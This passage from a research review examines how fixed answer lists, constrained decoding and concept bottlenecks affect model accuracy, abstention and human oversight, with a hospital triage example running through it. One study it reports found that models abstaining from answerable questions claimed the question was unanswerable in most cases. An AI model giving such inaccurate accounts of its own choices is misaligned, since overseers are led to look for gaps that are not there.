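| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run before the removal, so not knowing the mathematics explains little of the failure. GPT-5 still chose a wrong answer on these questions about one time in ten.

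Some wrong choices might be sensible gambles, since under this scoring an option with more than a 20% chance of being right gains points on average (4p − (1 − p) > 0 when p > 0.2). If so, a larger penalty should make models more cautious. Raising the penalty from 0.5 points to 2 moves the break-even chance from 11% to 33%, yet Gemini-3.0-Flash's error rate on questions it had always solved hardly changed, from 10.2% to 9.9%. The wording of the instructions mattered much more. When they mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, the same model's error rate was 31.2%. Telling a model that its list may be incomplete is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove the problem.

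Mathematics may also be an easier case, because a model can calculate an answer and check whether it is listed. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini made a wrong choice 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung warn that the two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested models that read images on photographs of birds, each with three wrong descriptions and "none of the above" as options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time, and InternVL_2.5-8B 17.7%. Picking at random would have given 25%, so both models seem to have been biased toward the descriptions.

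Both models chose "none of the above" almost every time when the wrong options for photographs of dogs came from unrelated domains, but they could not reject options that were nearly right. In the triage example, such a model might reject all five conditions for a patient with a burn, and still label Dev's headache and nausea an infection.

### Needless abstention

A model can also abstain when the correct answer is among the options. Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured this separately by keeping all four original bird descriptions, including the correct one, and adding "none of the above" as a fifth option. InternVL_2.5-8B's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. The same model had failed to abstain in most of the cases where it should have, so a general instruction to be more cautious would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

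Abstaining can be reasonable even when the right answer is among the options. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the photographs, InternVL_2.5-8B chose "none of the above" 85–97% of the time. Without that option, it had identified only 32.1% of the blurred birds from long descriptions that didn't name the species, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so it gave up few answers it knew by abstaining. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had little more basis for answering but abstained only 5–10% of the time.

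Offering a model the option "unknown" can change how it answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic questions whose answers were all definitely true or definitely false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. A random word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. In one response, the model explicitly used the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

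Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers the abstention, whatever its label. But it is not unreasonable for the models to treat "Cerulean" as a way to abstain, since a third choice beside "true" and "false" has few other plausible uses. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, so their choice was still somewhat informative.

Ling and colleagues asked the same questions again without the option to abstain, to find out how many abstentions were needless. The models got about 66% right, when guessing would have given 50%. If they guessed evenly whenever they didn't know the answer, they could solve about a third of these questions (0.32 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.66). The other abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models gave the question being unanswerable as the reason at least 94.6% of the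 time. A designer who believed those explanations would look for gaps in the list that weren't there.

The effect was small on ordinary four-option questions, where accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points, and in one model family it weakened as the models got larger, so it doesn't justify leaving "unknown" off every list. But a designer who adds "unknown" should also test the system on answerable cases and decide what happens after the system uses that label. The "other" label in the Tempe crash showed why the second step is needed.

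### Hiding terms from a biological ontology

*FlyAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested what an AI agent does when the term it needs is missing from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary of about 48,000 terms that biologists use to describe what genes do. The agents read scientific papers about 100 fruit-fly genes and assign standard terms to each gene. The researchers compare the results with the work of expert curators at FlyBase, the fruit-fly database.

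The main test has 770 correct gene-term pairs. In the missing-term version, Zhang and colleagues hid the terms in 124 of these pairs. The search tool no longer returned these terms, and the agent, a team of GPT-5-mini models, could not enter their identifiers. The agent had to choose an available term or propose a new one in its own words.

The score, called semantic recall, gives partial credit for related terms. For each correct term g, it finds the most similar term p among the agent's top-ranked predictions, and then averages these similarities over all n correct terms:

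recall = (1/n) × Σ maxₚ sim(g, p).

The similarity is 1 for an exact match and decreases with distance in the ontology. For example, when the hidden term was "adult heart development", the agent offered "heart development". If the similarity between these terms were 0.8 and the agent matched the gene's only other term exactly, its recall would be (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%, even though it had found only one of the two terms.

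Partial credit makes sense for this job because a curator who sees "heart development" knows where to look and can make the term more specific, whereas without an entry she would have to go back to the papers. Agents also choose terms that are too general even when the exact one is available. One agent recorded that a gene's product was located in the "sarcomere", a unit of muscle, where the curators had specified a part of it, the "Z disc".

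But partial credit can hide the effect of the missing terms. Recall was 48.4% for the hidden terms, only 7 percentage points lower than the 55.4% for the available ones. Since the agent could not enter a hidden term, virtually all of the 48.4% must have come from near misses. The agent could still describe the hidden concepts in its own words, but it rarely did. It proposed 49 descriptions across all 100 genes. Another language model matched 44 of them to some term in the full ontology, but only 6 matched a hidden term exactly, and the average similarity to the hidden terms was 0.19. Even if the 6 exact matches all belonged to different pairs, the agent identified fewer than 5% of the 124 missing concepts.

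The harm from a nearly correct answer depends on how people act on it. If a triage program answered "infection" for a patient with sepsis, it would earn substantial partial credit because the two terms are close in any sensible medical ontology, but the patient would be sent to wait. A test for that program would have to score the resulting action as well as how close the answer is to the correct label.

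The 7-point difference also doesn't isolate the effect of hiding terms, because Zhang and colleagues hid rare, highly specific terms that appeared in only one paper in the collection, and these would probably have been harder to find even if available. A fairer comparison would score the same 124 pairs with and without the restriction.

Zhang and colleagues call the hidden terms a proxy for novel concepts. But experts had already named all of them, and the Gene Ontology is public, so GPT-5-mini may have learned many of them in training. In the main test, the model reached a recall of 49.6% without reading any papers, compared with 53.6% after reading up to 16 per gene. It may therefore have needed only to remember a familiar term that the search tool no longer showed, which should be easier than forming a new concept. The scoring, however, may be too harsh on real discoveries, because an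 unmatched description would have earned nothing even if it captured something true that the curators had missed.

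## Experiments on restricting the form and content of a language model's answers

The fruit-fly agent could still describe a hidden term in its own words. Constrained decoding removes that freedom.

### Masking one token at a time

A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If p(x) is the model's own probability for the next token x, given the text so far, the masked probability is

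p′(x) = p(x) / Z if x is allowed, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the permitted answers are "treat now", "wait" and "send home", the first token has to be "treat", "wait" or "send", and after "treat" only "now" is left.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe this procedure as myopic, because it ignores where each token is likely to lead. Suppose a model is about to name a patient's condition. It gives "heart" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "stroke" 0.3, and the other 0.1 goes to forbidden tokens. After "heart", it would continue with "burn" nine times out of ten and with "attack" once. Heartburn is not one of the triage program's five conditions, but the mask has to let "heart" through because "heart attack" begins with it:

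| Answer | Model's own probability | After masking each token | After rescaling whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Stroke | 30% | 33% | 83% |
| Heart attack | 6% | 67% | 17% |

The model gave a stroke five times the probability of a heart attack, but after masking, a heart attack is twice as probable as a stroke. Rescaling the probabilities of whole answers would avoid this. That is easy with five conditions, but for most formats doing it exactly takes too long, so practical methods approximate it.

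### Limits on form and limits on content

Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed layout such as JSON, a text format with named fields. A hospital's software might expect {"condition": "stroke"}. A schema, which describes the permitted layout, limits only the form of the answer if it allows any text in the "condition" field. If the field accepts only five listed names, the schema also limits the content to a closed vocabulary. Janghoon Lee writes in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) that a list of ten tool names "restricts which answers exist".

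*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes format constraints from validity constraints, and adds a third kind, reasoning constraints, which dictate part of the model's working. Most of the published argument is about format constraints. A model that must answer in JSON can still give any answer, so a drop in its performance may be weak evidence about fixed ontologies.

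### The dispute over JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (*Let Me Speak Freely?*, 2024) had models answer the same questions in free text and in several structured formats. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 74.7% when the prompt only asked for JSON. When the prompt also specified the fields, its score fell to 49.3%. Almost all of its JSON parsed, so syntax errors can't explain the drop. Syntax errors may explain much of Claude 3 Haiku's larger drop, from 86.5% to 23.4%, because about 60% of its JSON answers to these problems failed to parse.

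One cause was the order of the fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of four names, every reply GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model generated its answer before writing out any reasoning.

Results were different on classification tasks such as DDXPlus, where a model picks a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on DDXPlus in JSON mode than in free text. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers reduced mistakes in choosing one.

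Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output. He found that one of the JSON prompts told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He rewrote the prompts and reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B. Structured output now scored higher on all three, by 78% to 77% on GSM8K, 77% to 73% on last letters and 44% to 41% on tracking shuffled objects.

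Kurt's objection to the prompts is convincing, but his own results are weaker evidence that structure helps. The last-letter test had 150 questions, so a four-point lead amounts to six questions. His schema also accepted only answers of exactly four capital letters, because every question contained four names. This restricted the content of the answers and supplied a correct fact about them, their length.

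### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured the effect of asking a model for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Six of the models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them. For these six, they compared each format with free text on the three reasoning tasks, both with and without enforcement, which gave 144 comparisons. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free text in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4.

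Most of the loss came from asking for a format, which lowered performance by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points but raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Asking for a structured answer seems to make answers worse by shortening the model's written reasoning. Of the structured answers, 71% were shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question, typically by about 160 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Letting it reason privately before giving a single structured answer improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11.

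Three of the four closed-weight models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no points when the prompt asked for a format, and often gained some. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. However, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

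In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 difficult competition mathematics problems and a long JSON form to fill in, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. The model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of its allotted tokens. When Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose, the model scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way.

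Fan's explanation is that producing structured output uses up capacity, which matters only when a problem is already hard for the model. The result for GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation, since it lost 28 points even with enough tokens to finish every answer. Having the models reason first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. On a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%, but that is a difference of only 7 answers in 133.

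Researchers have not settled how much of the accuracy loss from format restrictions comes from the prompt and how much from the decoder. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of it to the decoder. In its tests of three models, asking for JSON in the prompt had effects ranging from a 5.7-point loss in accuracy to a 3.4-point gain. Enforcing JSON in the decoder then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Designers probably have to measure both effects on the model and software they intend to use.

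### What a model can't compute without room to work

There is also a mathematical reason to let a model reason before it answers. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited depth of calculation for each token. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such a model must answer from a finite list and can write nothing else, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve without getting deeper as the problem grows, using simple gates that each switch on when enough of their inputs are on.

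Suppose a model is given a map of a hospital's one-way corridors and must say whether a porter can get from one ward to another. This is a standard problem called st-connectivity. If the model may output only "yes" or "no", it must work out the answer in a single step. No model of this kind can answer correctly for maps of every size unless the complexity class TC⁰ equals NL, a class that contains it, and most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

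The limit disappears if the grammar, the set of rules for permitted outputs, leaves space for working. Let G be the grammar of permitted answers and R a grammar for intermediate steps. Banerjee and colleagues replace G with

G′ → R G,

which means "working first, then an answer from the list". They prove that for any step-by-step procedure that finishes in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, some model can write out each step under G′ and end with the right answer. The proof shows that such a model exists, not that any particular model will manage it.

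The negative result covers only finite sets of outputs. It applies to a triage model that must immediately reply with one of three actions, but not to a JSON form with a free-text "reason" field. The proof doesn't depend on which actions are listed, so a longer list would not help. Letting the model reason before the mask takes effect would help, because the list would then leave the reasoning unrestricted. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, requires the model to decide from named concepts alone.

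Banerjee and colleagues built a decoder, also called CRANE, that applies the mask only between two markers the model writes around its formal expressions. On mathematics problems with symbols in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% with the mask always on, 29% with free reasoning and no mask, and 38% with CRANE. In a second test, models translated English arguments into formal logic, and the grammar allowed reasoning in comments. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0% without a mask, 39.4% with the mask always on, and 46.3% with CRANE. Even the constant mask helped in this test, because 43% of the unmasked translations were malformed and a logic program can't read them.

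### If the true answer is allowed

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that a mask can't lower the chance of the right answer, provided that the mask allows it. The simplest case is an answer of one token. Suppose Ana has a stroke, and the model gives "stroke" a probability of 0.55, the other four conditions 0.25 between them, and strings that aren't on the list 0.20. The mask removes the 0.20, so Z is 0.80 and the probability of "stroke" becomes

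0.55 / 0.80 ≈ 0.69.

For a longer answer, the probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the mask divides each one by its own Z. If the right answer has T tokens,

P′(right answer) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z is greater than 1, so the division can't reduce the probability. It raises the probability whenever the mask removes something the model might otherwise have written along the way. In the heartburn example, even the probability of a stroke rose, from 30% to 33%, though that of a heart attack rose far more.

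If the list leaves out the right answer, accuracy is zero. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to carbon monoxide poisoning, which Dev has, 0.20 to other unlisted strings, and 0.25 to the five listed conditions. Restricting the answer to the list rescales the five probabilities to sum to 1, which multiplies each by four. If "infection" started at 0.15, it ends at 0.60. The program reports an infection, and its answer looks the same as it would for a patient who has one.

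The software could record Z, which the mask normally discards, and treat a low value as a warning. Z is 0.25 for Dev and 0.80 for Ana. But a low Z can also mean that the model was about to begin with "The patient has", so someone would have to check how well Z predicts errors.

Nguyen and colleagues note that the right answer is usually allowed in practice because designers enforce only the format and accept any text in the answer field. The guarantee is therefore safest for limits on form, but their experiments found larger and more consistent gains from limits on content. In one set of last-letter tests, the models reasoned freely and then gave their answer in JSON:

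| Model | No mask | Form only | Form and exactly four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

In one case, a model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". Requiring a four-letter answer produced "oyaa". The restriction helped because the correct answer to every question had four letters. Dictating the reasoning was less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally raised scores, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

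Nguyen and colleagues also asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative, but forbade both of those labels and allowed only substitutes such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. The model could usually still express its judgement because the list had words for both sides, whereas none of the five conditions would work as a substitute for Dev.

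### Where the guarantee stops

The proof treats one exact string as correct, but a human reader may accept several. Suppose a patient is having a heart attack, and a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.5, its medical name "myocardial infarction" 0.3 and "stroke" 0.2. Without a mask, a doctor would count 80% of the answers as right. If the list contains "heart attack" and "stroke" but not the medical name, that share falls to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, even though the list includes a right answer.

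Something similar may have happened in Janghoon Lee's experiment with a router, a model that picks a software tool for each request or declines if none is suitable. He used 200 requests twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones. The mask allowed the ten names and "None". These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, in English, when it had to answer in one line:

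| | Chose the right tool | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 16.5% | 59.0% |
| Mask | 43.0% | 35.5% |

The mask made the router better at choosing tools and worse at declining, though "None" was always available. Lee tested three small models in English and Korean. Compared with free answers of up to 256 tokens, the mask significantly reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points, and increased them in none. Lee counted any text that included "None" before it named a tool as a refusal, so a model had many ways to decline until the mask limited it to "None" or one of ten tool names. This plausibly explains at least part of the loss, though he didn't test it directly.

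The mask also turned 698 wrong results on these requests into correct refusals, but in 545 of those cases the model had given no readable answer without the mask. Lee concludes that the mask repaired the model's output rather than its judgement.

His results give some support to recording Z. The share of probability that the mask removed at the first token strongly predicted the loss of accuracy when it was above about 48%, but not when it was lower. Dev's case, with 75% removed, is above that threshold and would deserve review. The threshold comes from tests of three small models choosing tools, so a hospital would need to find its own.

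### Valid schema, wrong answer

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, looked at models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. He gave three of them, all with fewer than two billion parameters, 1,000 short problems each in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks:

| | Prompt asks for JSON | Software enforces the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right | 19.7% | 11.0% |
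| Output fits the schema but the answer is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Before enforcement, many errors came as broken JSON, which other software could reject. Afterwards, almost all of them came as valid JSON, so an engineer who monitored only the first row would think the system had improved. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did become more accurate with enforcement, because it had been so bad at writing JSON unaided.

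Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries fitted the schema whether or not the software enforced it, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with a prompt alone to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as a 30-minute meeting booked for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

The schema allowed any positive whole number of minutes, so 30 was available. If the model already wrote valid entries every time, a mask that removed only invalid ones should have changed nothing, so something else about the enforced mode must have differed. The software may have required a particular order or spacing of the fields, which a validity check would ignore but which could alter what the model wrote next. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs enforced the schema, so the software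 can matter as well as the schema. In a smaller study of four models, solving the problem first and formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the model filled in the schema directly.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), which covers five models and 14 tasks, likewise reports that masking fixed the structure but left errors of meaning, to an extent that depended on model size. Long forms create a further problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) had commercial models extract data from documents, some with a schema of 369 fields. A model that gets stuck on one field can normally skip it or leave it empty and still get the rest right. Enforcing the schema can remove that option, and accuracy sometimes fell as a result. Allowing "unknown" as a value in every field can avoid some of this, though the router's results with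 "None" suggest that a model may not use it often enough.

### Benchmarks whose answers always fit

Except for the film reviews with forbidden labels, these experiments almost always used questions whose correct answer the schema allowed. The last letters of four names always make a four-letter answer, and AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999. Every patient in DDXPlus has one of its 49 diseases, and the router could choose "None" when no tool could handle a request. The scores therefore apply only when the list of allowed answers is complete, and they exclude cases where the correct answer is missing and accuracy would be zero.

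A rough calculation shows how many such cases it would take to cancel the benefit. Let u be a model's accuracy without a list, c its accuracy with a list that contains the answer, and q the share of cases in which the list omits it. With the list, overall accuracy is (1 − q)c, so the list improves on free answers only if

q < 1 − u/c.

On the last-letter task, the four-letter rule raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, so its break-even share is about 25%. The rule raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 87.6% to 92.8%, so its break-even share is under 6%. The more accurate model has less to gain from a list, so fewer omissions make the list a net loss.

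This assumes that free answers are as accurate on the omitted cases as on the others, and that all errors are equally serious, which they aren't in an emergency department. If the model writes "possible carbon monoxide poisoning, or perhaps flu", a strict marker might give it no credit, but the nurse would know to check Dev's blood. She would have no reason to check it if the model could write only "infection".

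## Experiments on making a model reason through named concepts

A concept bottleneck limits how a model reasons, whereas constrained decoding limits only the words it can write. The model first describes each case using a fixed list of named concepts, then chooses its answer using only that description. A triage model might record "headache: yes, nausea: yes, fever: no" for a patient and conclude "wait". A nurse who spotted a wrong entry could correct it and have the model answer again.

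### Two networks with a list between them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current form. One neural network, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray of a knee, and gives a score to each named concept, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". A second network, f, receives only those scores and grades the arthritis:

x → c → y, with the answer equal to f(g(x)).

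If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur score alone, and the model recalculates the grade. This is the main attraction for oversight, because an ordinary network has no such score for her to correct.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. In grading arthritis from 0 to 3, the best concept models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On birds, the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, while the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%.

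The researchers then replaced some of the X-ray model's scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and the "true" values mostly came from one radiologist's earlier reading, so the result shows how much accurate corrections could help, but not how much a busy doctor's corrections would.

The list of concepts also helped when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the best concept models. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the network that identifies concepts was trained on examples of it against many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on the background. Koh and colleagues don't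 expect every list of concepts to give this protection.

### What the list has to contain

The design assumes that the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the answer:

p(y | c) = p(y | c, x).

A list of concepts is complete if someone who already knows the concepts would learn nothing more about the answer by looking at the picture. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) say it is unrealistic to expect a finite list of human concepts to describe any complicated task completely.

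Suppose two equally common bird species share every concept on the list, such as grey wings, a short beak and a white belly. Anyone who has only the true concepts must guess between the two species and will be right 50% of the time. But the first network produces scores rather than yes-or-no answers. It might give "white belly" a score just below 0.95 for most birds of one species and just above 0.95 for most birds of the other. Every score still counts as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. If 80% of the birds in each species fall on their species' side of 0.95, the second network can learn that cut-off and reach 80% accuracy.

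The extra information is called leakage. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as

leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts,

or zero if the difference is negative. Here it is 80 − 50 = 30 points. Now suppose a birdwatcher confirms that each bird has a white belly and sets the score to exactly 1. Every bird lands on the same side of the cut-off, and accuracy drops back to 50%. Her entries were all true, and they made the model worse.

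Kalampalikis and colleagues found almost exactly this with pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Their eight concepts included "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so even a model that read all eight perfectly would identify only 60% of the pictures. The usual concept bottleneck identified 91.2%, about 31 points of which came from leakage. As the researchers corrected more of its concept readings, its accuracy fell towards 60%.

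This measure can miss leakage because it counts only accuracy above what the true concepts allow. If the list of concepts is complete, the true concepts allow 100% accuracy, and no model can exceed that, whatever information its scores contain.

### Why the bottleneck lets other information through

Almudévar and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, one concept's internal value could encode the entire picture. As with the reporter in eliciting latent knowledge, both the intended solution and the unintended one can fit the training labels.

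One test used computer-drawn scenes in which the model had to name an object's shape. The named concepts were the object's colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about its shape. The usual concept bottleneck still got every shape right. Its internal values also reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by about a fifth, although orientation was not a named concept and was irrelevant to the task.

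Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty that pushes each internal value towards the value predictable from its concept alone, so all objects of the same colour get nearly the same value for colour. At its strictest, the penalty removed the extra information about orientation, and accuracy on shapes fell from 100% to 30.1%.

The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 70.5%, but the internal values still reduced uncertainty about attributes missing from the list by 17.6%, compared with 18.5% before. The small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to rely on the named concepts alone.

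Some newer designs have an even simpler flaw. To avoid paying people to label concepts, they use a vision-language model to score how well each concept's name matches a picture. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that several of these designs use only linear steps. Let v be the list of numbers with which an image network summarizes a picture. One matrix, W₁, turns v into concept scores, and another, W₂, turns the scores into an answer:

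W₂W₁v = Wv.

The two matrices multiply into a single matrix W. With enough varied concepts, W can be any matrix, including the one a classifier without concepts would have learned.

Tapli and colleagues checked this by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters. Linear models still scored above 85% on photographs of 100 classes, and did so again with vocabulary from an article on Roman law. Adding a non-linear step before the concept scores made the choice of concepts matter, and random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so even the scores for meaningless strings carried a great deal of information about the pictures.

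### The defence of leakage

If complete lists are rare, a model that uses only the concepts on its list will often be inaccurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) concludes that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%.

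Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part R supplies whatever the concepts C leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The right-hand side is the information that the picture X adds about the answer Y once the concepts are known. It is zero when the list of concepts is complete. The second condition, localization, requires that the information the model uses about a named concept stay in the part that a correction changes. Otherwise a person could correct "white belly" while a copy of the old value, somewhere among the 500, still affected the answer.

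To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training step that sets every named concept to its true value for each picture and penalizes the model if its answer is then wrong. The model with 500 unnamed values hardly responded to corrections without this step, but corrections raised its accuracy once training included it.

The model also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as one without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs each model weighted most heavily, and on average 4.31 of the five matched. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting points matched on 4.45, and a leaky model without the extra training step matched on 2.01.

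But that comparison covers only the largest weights, and hundreds of small ones can add up. The leaky model gets 26 more birds right in every 100, so it must be using something outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the leaky model's explanations are partial, but replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either.

This reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. Neither model's concepts can explain the first if the distinguishing feature is missing from the list. But the strict model's concepts do account for its answer, even a wrong one, so a reader can see what information the model didn't use. With the leaky model, she can't tell whether the concepts or the unnamed values determined the answer. The extra 26 points are probably worth that for sorting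 bird photographs, but they may not be for a decision that someone has to justify to a patient.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Correcting a concept to its true value can make the final prediction worse, even when nothing leaks. Suppose f simply adds a score for bone spurs to a score for joint narrowing, and the true values are 2 and 2. If the first network gives 1 and 3, the two errors cancel and the total is still correct at 4. A radiologist who corrects only the bone spur score raises the total to 5, and she has to correct the other score too to bring it back to 4.

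Koh and colleagues had already found that when they trained both networks together and gave little weight to the concept labels, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error on the X-rays.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that a true correction can increase the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, which are the two conditions for benign leakage. The conditions describe what information the model holds and where, but not how the second network will respond to a combination of values it has never processed.

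They also tested models on birds. They drew up 80 incomplete lists of 50 concepts each, trained models with unnamed values on every list, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training step, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. Harm was more common when the list left out more of what mattered.

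Verghese and colleagues then added a second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error. The share of orders in which any correction increased the error, even slightly, fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The worst increases were small on average, and the new penalty shrank them by a further 93%.

Even so, correcting only some of the entries is the case that matters in practice. A nurse with a minute to spare might check three entries out of 50, and she couldn't know whether the remaining errors had been cancelling out the ones she fixed.

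### Yes-or-no concepts, unnamed channels and captions

The most direct remedy is for the first network to pass on yes-or-no answers instead of scores. The second network would then receive identical inputs for the two bird species in the earlier example, and accuracy would return to 50%. Extra information could get through only if the first network gave a false answer about some concept, which people can check for.

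Another remedy is to let the extra information through openly. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes designs that add an unnamed channel, or side channel, from the input to the answer. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested both remedies on their clothing pictures, with the original eight concepts and with three more, about seasons, that made the list complete. They also tried restricting which concepts could affect which answers, so that "tops" could influence only the three garments it covers:

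| Design | Eight concepts (true values allow 60%) | Eleven concepts (true values allow 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier without concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Usual concept bottleneck | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Restricted links | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Restricted links and an unnamed channel | 92.4% | 92.4% |

With the complete list, all the designs do about equally well, so strictness barely reduces performance. With the incomplete list, both strict designs stay below the 60% ceiling, as they should. These results don't support the claim in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) that yes-or-no concepts leak more than scores.

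Yes-or-no answers can also discard legitimate information about how unsure the first network was. A score of 0.6 for "hooked beak" shows that uncertainty to the second network, but a plain "yes" doesn't. This may be why yes-or-no concepts scored 67.0% on birds and the usual bottleneck scored 73.8%, even though the true concepts were enough to identify every species.

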